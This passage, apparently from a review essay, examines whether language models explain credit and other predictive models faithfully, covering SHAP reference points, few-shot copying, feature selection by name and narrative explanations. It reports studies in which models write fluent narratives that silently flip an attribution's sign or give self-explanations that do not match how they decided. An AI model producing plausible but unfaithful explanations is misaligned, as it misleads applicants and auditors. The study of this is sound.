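| $\beta_jx_j$ | −7.00 | +0.60 |
| $\beta_j(x_j-\text{average})$ | +0.15 | +0.40 |

When contributions are measured from zero, the credit score has by far the largest one, and it lowers the risk. Inquiries matter more when contributions are measured from the average, and the applicant's slightly low score then raises the risk. The model and its prediction are the same in both rows, since the intercept changes to offset the difference. Measuring from zero will put the credit score at or near the top for almost everyone, including the applicant with the worst score, whose score will still be counted as lowering the risk.

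The units matter less than the starting point. Rescaling a feature doesn't change its SHAP value, and here it leaves the product approximately unchanged. The product can change slightly because the researchers used L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and whose effect depends on the units.

Geng and colleagues do not mention scaling or centring the features, and their examples suggest that they did not centre them. The borrower whom the logistic regression rates as lowest-risk has a credit score of 710 to 714, which is ordinary among the five borrowers they print, whose scores range from 680 to 804. Yet this borrower's highest and lowest credit scores rank second and third among the features.

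If the features were not centred, a language model could answer sensibly and still score below chance. A credit analyst explaining why a borrower is risky would look for values that are worse than usual, but the reference would give more weight to features whose values are far from zero. Recalculating the reference with SHAP's formula for linear models, $\beta_j(x_j-\text{average})$, and rescoring the existing replies would show how much of the difference between 0.064 and 0.233 comes from the reference.

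Several of the 24 features also carry almost the same information, which complicates scoring for both black boxes. The highest credit score is exactly four points above the lowest for all five borrowers whose records are printed. The loan's grade is the first character of its sub-grade, and the monthly payment follows from the amount, the interest rate and the number of payments. For a $2,000 loan at 11.7% over 36 months, the standard formula gives $66.14, and the data contain $66.16. If a language model names the interest rate and the reference names the sub-grade, the answer does not count as a match, although the two may be nearly interchangeable as explanations of why the borrower looks risky.

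### What the two examples add

Including two examples improved every score, with the largest gains for the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues attribute this to logistic regression's simple additive structure, which they think is easier to pick up than XGBoost's interactions. As with the explanation prompt, the language model could be copying, since the examples contain finished rankings.

The examples are the borrowers with the highest and lowest predicted risk in the training data. For the logistic regression, their top features are:

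| Borrower | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | loan amount | monthly payment | sub-grade | inquiries |
| Lowest risk | annual income | highest credit score | lowest credit score | sub-grade |

Geng and colleagues also print a complete ranking for a borrower they call representative in the copying task. They don't name the black box, but it is probably the logistic regression. The ranking begins with the highest credit score, the lowest credit score, sub-grade and annual income, which are the lowest-risk borrower's four features in a different order. A language model that copied the lowest-risk borrower's example would get a perfect FA for the representative borrower without using any of the representative borrower's values. Four features picked at random from the seven in the table would score 0.57 on average for this borrower, while GPT-4-turbo averaged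 0.515 over all 500 borrowers.

Testing how well copying does in general, not just for one borrower, requires scoring each example's list, unchanged, against the references for all 500 borrowers. Geng and colleagues don't report this baseline, so it is unclear whether GPT-4-turbo learned anything from the examples beyond which names tend to appear in the answers.

Extreme cases also make poor examples. The lowest-risk borrower has a recorded income of $6 million but borrowed only $5,000, which might be a data error. Income unsurprisingly ranks first for this person, but that reveals little about borrowers who earn $40,000. Two typical borrowers with different rankings might have been more useful.

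### Reasons that a lender must give

Geng and colleagues asked for four features because lenders usually explain a decision with a few main reasons. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific, principal reasons for the decision. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

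A plausible guess does not meet that standard. If a model declined someone mainly because of the loan's purpose, a letter that gives the applicant's debt as the reason is wrong, however reasonable it sounds. The applicant might spend a year paying off debt and be declined again.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to find the reasons, such as identifying the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. This method compares the applicant with an average, as SHAP does, and picks out only factors that counted against the applicant. A ranking by the size of $\beta_jx_j$ makes no such comparison and can include factors that counted in the applicant's favor. Geng and colleagues warn that agreement with SHAP or with coefficients doesn't make an explanation legally sufficient.

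### A health study that tested something else

*IMPACT* (Mohanty, Francis and colleagues, 2025), a study of disease prevention, contains no experiment on whether language models given a few examples can reproduce attribution patterns similar to those of established explainers. Geng and colleagues nevertheless cite it in their review of earlier research as having shown that the models can.

Mohanty and colleagues built a system that recommends changes to lower a person's risk of stroke and diabetes at the same time. The black boxes are two tree ensembles, an XGBoost model trained on 5,110 stroke records and a LightGBM model trained on 768 diabetes records. The user types a request, and Google's Gemini turns it into a database query that retrieves information about the features. A genetic algorithm then produces the explanation. It generates many candidate sets of feature values, runs both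 black boxes on them, and keeps and recombines the best, for up to 40 generations.

The output is a set of counterfactuals with lower predicted risks. Gemini does not rank features, and Mohanty and colleagues do not compare the method with LIME or SHAP. The study therefore provides no evidence that language models explain health models better than credit models.

One table lists six recommended profiles for a 32-year-old man. In all six, he smokes and has hypertension and heart disease, yet his predicted probability of a stroke is about 1 in 100,000, which contradicts medical knowledge. The labels in the table may be reversed. If they are correct, the genetic algorithm has found a combination that the stroke model wrongly rates as low-risk.

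A language model given only the feature names would surely list smoking, hypertension and heart disease as reasons for a high risk. Although medically correct, that explanation would misdescribe how this black box makes its predictions. The genetic algorithm exposed the problem because it queries the black box and doesn't use prior medical knowledge.

### Choosing features by name

Knowing a subject can still be very useful for the related task of choosing features for a new model. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only the names of the features and the outcome. In one version, the language model scored one feature at a time from 0 to 1, rating, for instance, how important blood pressure is for predicting heart failure. The researchers then trained a conventional model on the highest-scoring features and measured how well it predicted.

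On 14 smaller datasets, including two on credit and two on diabetes, GPT-4's feature choices were competitive with those of LASSO, a standard method that selects features by fitting a penalised linear model to the data. On hospital records with about 3,000 features, GPT-4 matched one of the best data-driven methods. Memorisation can't explain all of these results, because Jeong and colleagues included data published after the models' training ended and hospital data that are not public.

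This result is consistent with the near-random scores in the credit study because the two tasks have different criteria for success. In Jeong and colleagues' task, any set of features that predicts the outcome well is a good answer, and there may be many such sets. If sub-grade and interest rate carry nearly the same information about borrowers, either is a good choice. A faithful explanation must identify which of them the black box uses, and that depends on the particular model rather than on facts about borrowers in general.

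Jeong and colleagues also compared GPT-4's scores with six measures of feature importance, including SHAP values from an XGBoost model. Scores from larger language models generally agreed more with these measures, but didn't consistently follow any one of them. The researchers note that datasets with identical feature names can have arbitrarily different relationships among those features.

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) tested this dependence on names in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, summary statistics for each feature with the original names, with anonymous names, or with the names shuffled so that every name was on the wrong column. The model selected the same number of features each time. The table shows how well XGBoost predicted from the selected features, averaged over three datasets with numerical outcomes and three with classes.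 The last row is calculated from the differences that Memar and colleagues report.

| Names | Numerical outcomes ($R^2$) | Classes (ROC-AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.556 | 0.775 |
| Anonymous | 0.359 | 0.759 |
| Shuffled | 0.395 | 0.767 |

Correct names helped a lot with numerical outcomes and only slightly with classes. Wrong names were no worse on average than no names, but they did serious harm on a dataset of house prices, where $R^2$ fell from 0.886 with the original names to 0.542 with shuffled ones. With the shuffled names, the language model selected many of the same labels but none of the same columns. It had relied on the labels even though the prompt included each column's mean and range.

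Part of the reason may be that the prompt contained no information about how each column relates to the outcome, so the names were the best clue available. A perturbation prompt would supply that information, but it is unclear whether a language model would then rely more on the rows than on the names. Work on feature selection gives some reason to doubt that it would. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2024) distinguishes selection based on sample values from selection based on descriptions, and emphasises that the second is effective and robust.

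Feature names don't always help with credit data. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) re-examines published results from TabLLM, a method that turns table rows into sentences so that a language model can classify them. On a German credit dataset, the real feature names gave an AUROC 0.09 higher than altered names, but 0.13 lower than a prompt with only the values. The values-only prompt also dropped the sentence template, so the names may not have caused the whole 0.13 difference.

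### When the language model makes the credit decision

A language model's general knowledge might help it explain its own decisions better than those of XGBoost. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) estimate the probability that LendingClub borrowers would repay. A LightGBM model trained on the same 21 features had an ROC-AUC of 0.73, and the language models ranged from 0.61 to 0.67 without any training on the loans.

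The researchers then treated each language model as a black box and calculated SHAP values for 250 loans. This took about 440 calls per loan, or 110,000 for each of the three models. They also had the language models classify each feature's effect on an application as positive, negative or neutral.

According to the abstract, these self-explanations often disagree with SHAP. The detailed comparison shows closer agreement but covers only two features, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. All three language models' explanations gave the expected direction for both features, and the SHAP values matched in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma's explanation that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower, since the SHAP values suggest that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment.

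The test is also easy to pass, because the prompt for these statements names a feature but includes no borrower or prediction. The language model can answer from general knowledge about lending, which it presumably also used to make its predictions, so agreement doesn't require insight into its own workings.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a language model classified points in 20 two-dimensional datasets and stated the rule it had used. The stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of the 20. Such a rule could still accurately describe how the model made wrong predictions, but the study also found cases in which the model's predictions did not match its explanation.

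The SHAP values from the loan experiment also show how a language model's priorities can differ from those of a trained model. These are the average sizes of the SHAP values for three of the features:

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Term of the loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

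The language models relied most on the loan's grade, while LightGBM relied more on the finer sub-grade. LightGBM's third most important feature was the loan's term (36 or 60 months), which the language models barely used. If they explained LightGBM by the features they rely on themselves, they would probably leave out the term.

### Knowledge that hides an unusual rule

The interest rate is a more serious case because the models differ on the direction of its effect. All three language models treated a high rate as a sign that the borrower might not repay. AlMarri and colleagues found that higher rates raised LightGBM's predicted probability of repayment. Correlated features may explain this result. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so the sub-grade already accounts for most of the risk that the rate reflects, and the rate's remaining effect could be in the opposite direction.

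An auditor would want to know about this rule, since it might fail if the lender changed how it sets rates. An explanation based on general knowledge would almost certainly state the opposite, and it would look right to anyone who works in lending. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which argues for explaining tabular models by typical examples, warns more generally that language models may bring in correlations from their training text instead of the patterns in the dataset, and that their fluent explanations can give readers a false sense of understanding.

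Average scores can hide this problem. Suppose that of 100 lenders' models, 95 rely mainly on debt and the other five rely on the borrower's state because of an error in their data. A language model that always answers "debt" is right 95% of the time, but it gives the five faulty models the same explanation as the rest, so its answers can't help anyone find them.

The same knowledge could help when the evidence is weak, as it is for the weaker features in a prompt with 16 perturbations. If a language model has learned that annual income usually matters more than the number of open accounts, it could use this to rank the two when the rows show a near tie. Ideally, it would rely on this knowledge only where the rows are unclear.

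Neither of the main studies shows whether language models can strike this balance, because Kroeger and colleagues hid the feature names in their tabular data and Geng and colleagues left out the perturbations. An experiment could combine names and perturbations by planting an unusual rule in a credit model, such as declining anyone with more than ten open accounts, and running the same perturbation prompt once with real feature names and once with letters. If the language model finds the rule with letters but misses it with names, its knowledge of credit has interfered. For a tree-based credit model, the perturbations would also need to be large enough to move some borrowers across the ten-account limit.

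## What readers gain from explanations written by a language model

Planting a known rule in the predictive model would test which features a language model names, but not the rest of the letter that an applicant reads. Kroeger and colleagues scored the ranking in each reply but not the sentences around it.

Other researchers have studied the prose, mostly by having the language model restate an attribution from SHAP or another established method as a short narrative. Their results are therefore weak evidence about narratives based on perturbations, where the language model may also get the feature ranking wrong.

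### Convincing stories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write narratives about random forests that predicted creditworthiness, exam results and football awards. In the prompt, they supplied the SHAP values and told GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, ending with a summary.

In one survey, 66 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases. They saw the features but not the SHAP values, so they could not check whether a narrative matched those values. Among 36 data scientists who did see the SHAP values, the figure was 77.8%. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. Of the data scientists, 91.7% thought the narratives would make a general audience feel more confident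 in its understanding, but only 38.9% felt more confident themselves.

A convincing narrative can still get simple facts wrong. In one published example, GPT-4 writes that a rejected loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the table lists the housing as rented. It also calls savings of less than 100 Deutsche Marks "significant".

Another survey suggests that the evidence behind a story matters little to its readers. Martens and colleagues gave 82 people images that a classifier had mislabeled, such as a lighthouse labeled as a missile. The respondents wrote their own account of each error and compared it with GPT-4's. Some of GPT-4's prompts included a counterfactual, a part of the image that changed the label when blurred. For the lighthouse, this was a cloud.

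When GPT-4 was given the counterfactual, which showed what had changed the classifier's answer, respondents found its explanations at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. Without the counterfactual, GPT-4 had to guess, and in one case it attributed the answer to a lighthouse's elongated shape. Respondents still found these guesses at least as convincing as their own explanations 66.8% of the time, so most of the persuasive effect did not depend on the counterfactual.

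### What readers could do with them

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension with 68 people acting as bank employees. Each person answered four kinds of question, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot.

| Task | Correct with narrative | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changes in two features would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
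| Select the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the black box | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The large difference in the top row is good evidence that the narratives were easier to read. But GPT-4 had to end each narrative with a summary, so respondents may only have had to match one summary with another. Predicting the effect of a change is a better test of whether they understood the black box. The narratives' advantage on that task is 16 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. In a two-sided test, the p-value would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

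Every question, including the plot and narrative versions of the same one, also concerned a different applicant. If all respondents saw the same eight applicants, each row compares one applicant's narrative with another applicant's plot, and one case may have been easier. Showing half the respondents the plot and the other half the narrative for the same applicant would have removed this problem.

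The credit decisions don't show whether narratives help people catch the black box's mistakes, because respondents scored a point for agreeing with it even if it was wrong.

People's impressions of their own performance were also unreliable. In this survey, 72.1% of respondents favoured the narratives for speed, but they took 10.6% longer on average to answer with a narrative than with a plot, though this difference was not significant.

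### Higher ratings for understanding and trust

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, provides only self-reports. It recruited 128 people online, most of them with a university degree. They saw seven visual explanations, including SHAP and LIME plots, once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The order was reversed half the time so that practice would not favour one version.

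After each scenario, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The text raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings for understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and people who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

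Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the model better or trusted it more appropriately. A trust rating can rise as easily for a wrong prediction as for a right one. They found that the rise in trust was closely associated with the rise in perceived understanding, but participants might have rated both higher just because they liked the text.

The prompt also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements from the source studies, so the texts contained more than an interpretation of the picture. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, its text included the result that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Participants who saw only the heatmap did not see this favorable result. The circuit board had the largest gain in understanding and one of the two largest in trust, so some of the effect may have come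 from the reported accuracy improvement.

### Language models in place of human readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' performance instead of their opinions, but the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The black box was an XGBoost model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Each task in the next table had two versions. Both included the SHAP values, at least for the forecast in question, and one added a narrative about them.

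| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples, with narratives only in the examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise ordinary forecasts as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
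| Recognise forecasts from falsified data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains in the first four rows is statistically significant. The same task with the same narratives gave 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in another, so differences of a few points mean little. A useful benefit is still possible. For predicting how the forecast moves, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to a 137% increase.

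The second experiment also included placebo narratives, which described a different week's forecast. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Both increases were small. The wrong narrative raised confidence more than half as much as the right one, although its increase over no narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

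For the bottom row, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's past consumption so that it looked low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks. The narratives correctly described how the black box had used these numbers, and the judges then missed more of the bad forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a reduced ability to detect unreliable predictions. But the narratives roughly tripled the odds of a "reliable" verdict for both ordinary and falsified weeks. The judges seem to have become more trusting in general, but not much worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. This still matters to anyone who depends on the warnings, because the judges gave only half as many.

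These results may not apply to people. Both judges could read a table of SHAP values, so the narrative mostly repeated what they already had. Someone who can't read the table could gain more from the narrative, but may also be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Checking a narrative against its attribution

Geng and colleagues found that language models almost never made mistakes when copying a ranked list, but a narrative also has to convey each feature's sign and value. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduces an automatic check of such narratives. One language model writes the narrative, another extracts the rank, sign and value of every feature mentioned in it, and a script compares these with the attribution in the original prompt.

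Suppose a lender's black box gives an applicant a high risk of default, and SHAP produces the contributions in the table below. The lower risk from a high interest rate looks odd, but AlMarri and colleagues found the same direction in their LightGBM model. A language model might write:

*The applicant's debt of $42,000 did most to raise the predicted risk. The interest rate of 18% also raised it considerably, since expensive loans are harder to repay. Four recent credit inquiries added a little more.*

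| Feature | Supplied rank, value and contribution | Extracted rank, value and sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1, $42,000, +0.12 | 1, $42,000, + | all correct |
| Interest rate | 2, 18%, −0.07 | 2, 18%, + | wrong sign |
| Inquiries | 3, 4, +0.03 | 3, 4, + | all correct |

Each score is the share of extracted items that match:

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{\text{features with the correct sign}}{\text{features mentioned}}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

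Rank and value agreement are both 3/3. The narrative gets eight of nine details right, but the ninth hides the black box's strangest behavior. The stated reason is that expensive loans are harder to repay, which is sensible but unrelated to how the black box used the rate.

This check measures faithfulness to the attribution, so if SHAP misrepresents the black box, a perfectly faithful narrative will repeat the mistake. The check also doesn't penalize omissions, so a narrative that mentioned only the debt would score 1 on everything.

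Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues applied the check to narratives about 60 predictions, each covering four features. The next table gives ranges across four runs. For the last column, the researchers reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign before giving the attribution to the language model, then counted how often the model flipped a sign back in its narrative.

| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signs flipped back |
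|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 29–31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 24–27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 15–18% |
| The researchers themselves | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | not tested |

When given accurate attributions, GPT-4o got three or four of 240 signs wrong or left them unclear, slightly fewer than the human writers. This depended on detailed instructions, and with a short prompt, sign agreement fell to between 0.77 and 0.92 across the four language models.

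The last column is more worrying. In the data on exam results, the researchers had altered the table so that a student's past failures appeared to make passing more likely. The language models restored the original sign most often for this feature, and here they happened to be right. But a black box with a faulty rule could produce the same table without any tampering, and the narrative would then hide the fault.

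Some of these reversals may have happened during extraction, because GPT-4o read all the narratives and might also have interpreted an implausible sentence in the more sensible direction. In a separate validation, it flagged all 60 narratives written from scrambled attributions, but one wrong rank or sign was enough for a flag, so the test doesn't establish how accurately it reads each sign.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) skip the extraction and have GPT-4o grade a narrative directly against the SHAP values. They also grade completeness, which catches omissions. An early version of the grader regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the numbers were correct. After they added an instruction about direction, its accuracy grades agreed with human labels for 48 of 50 narratives. But they had adjusted the prompt using the same 50, so the grader may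 do worse on new ones.

The grader had trouble with some of the other narratives. It gave every narrative in a set about malicious PDF files zero for accuracy, possibly because it had no data to check comparisons such as "larger file size". Adding handwritten examples to the prompt improved the style of the narratives but lowered their accuracy scores from 4.0 to between 3.1 and 3.3 out of 4. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the examples confused the language model writing the narratives, but the grader's errors could account for part of the drop.

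### Does better prose lead to misplaced trust?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that language models can mislead readers when they explain their own answers. Training on human writing and human feedback makes these models good at giving reasons that people find sensible, but it does not ensure that the reasons match how the model reached its answer. A doctor who accepts a sensible but false explanation of a diagnosis may choose the wrong treatment.

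The argument also applies to narratives about other models, because the reader faces the same temptation. But the lender can compare the narrative with an attribution, which is not available when a language model explains itself.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test readers. The placebo narratives support their concern, but only for language models. Truss and colleagues cite research on people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations. Participants picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after the advice stopped.

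There is also evidence that false claims need not sound odd. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the perplexity of the reasons in their narratives, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity rose for 42 of the 47 reasons they rewrote by hand to be unreasonable. When language models wrote reasons from the flipped attributions, perplexity did not rise consistently, and it fell for Llama and Mistral. The models apparently found ordinary-sounding reasons for most of the false claims, although they also flipped some signs back, which would have kept perplexity down too.

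Bare plots also mislead people, so removing the prose would not remove the misplaced trust. Only 33.8% of Martens and colleagues' respondents could choose the right summary from a SHAP plot. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Lukassen and colleagues cite one study in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone, and another in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI system's wrong recommendations.

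Readers can misunderstand plots, which is a good reason not to treat them as a safe default, but it doesn't excuse a false narrative. A reader who misunderstands a plot can still find the correct sign by returning to it or asking someone who knows how to read it. If the applicant's letter contains only the false narrative, the applicant can't recover the correct sign for the interest rate from the letter.

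As a compromise, Zytek and colleagues propose that the software hide any narrative that fails the check and show the usual graph instead. This would protect the applicant from the wrong sentence about the interest rate, but leave them with the kind of graph that two-thirds of respondents in the credit survey could not summarise.
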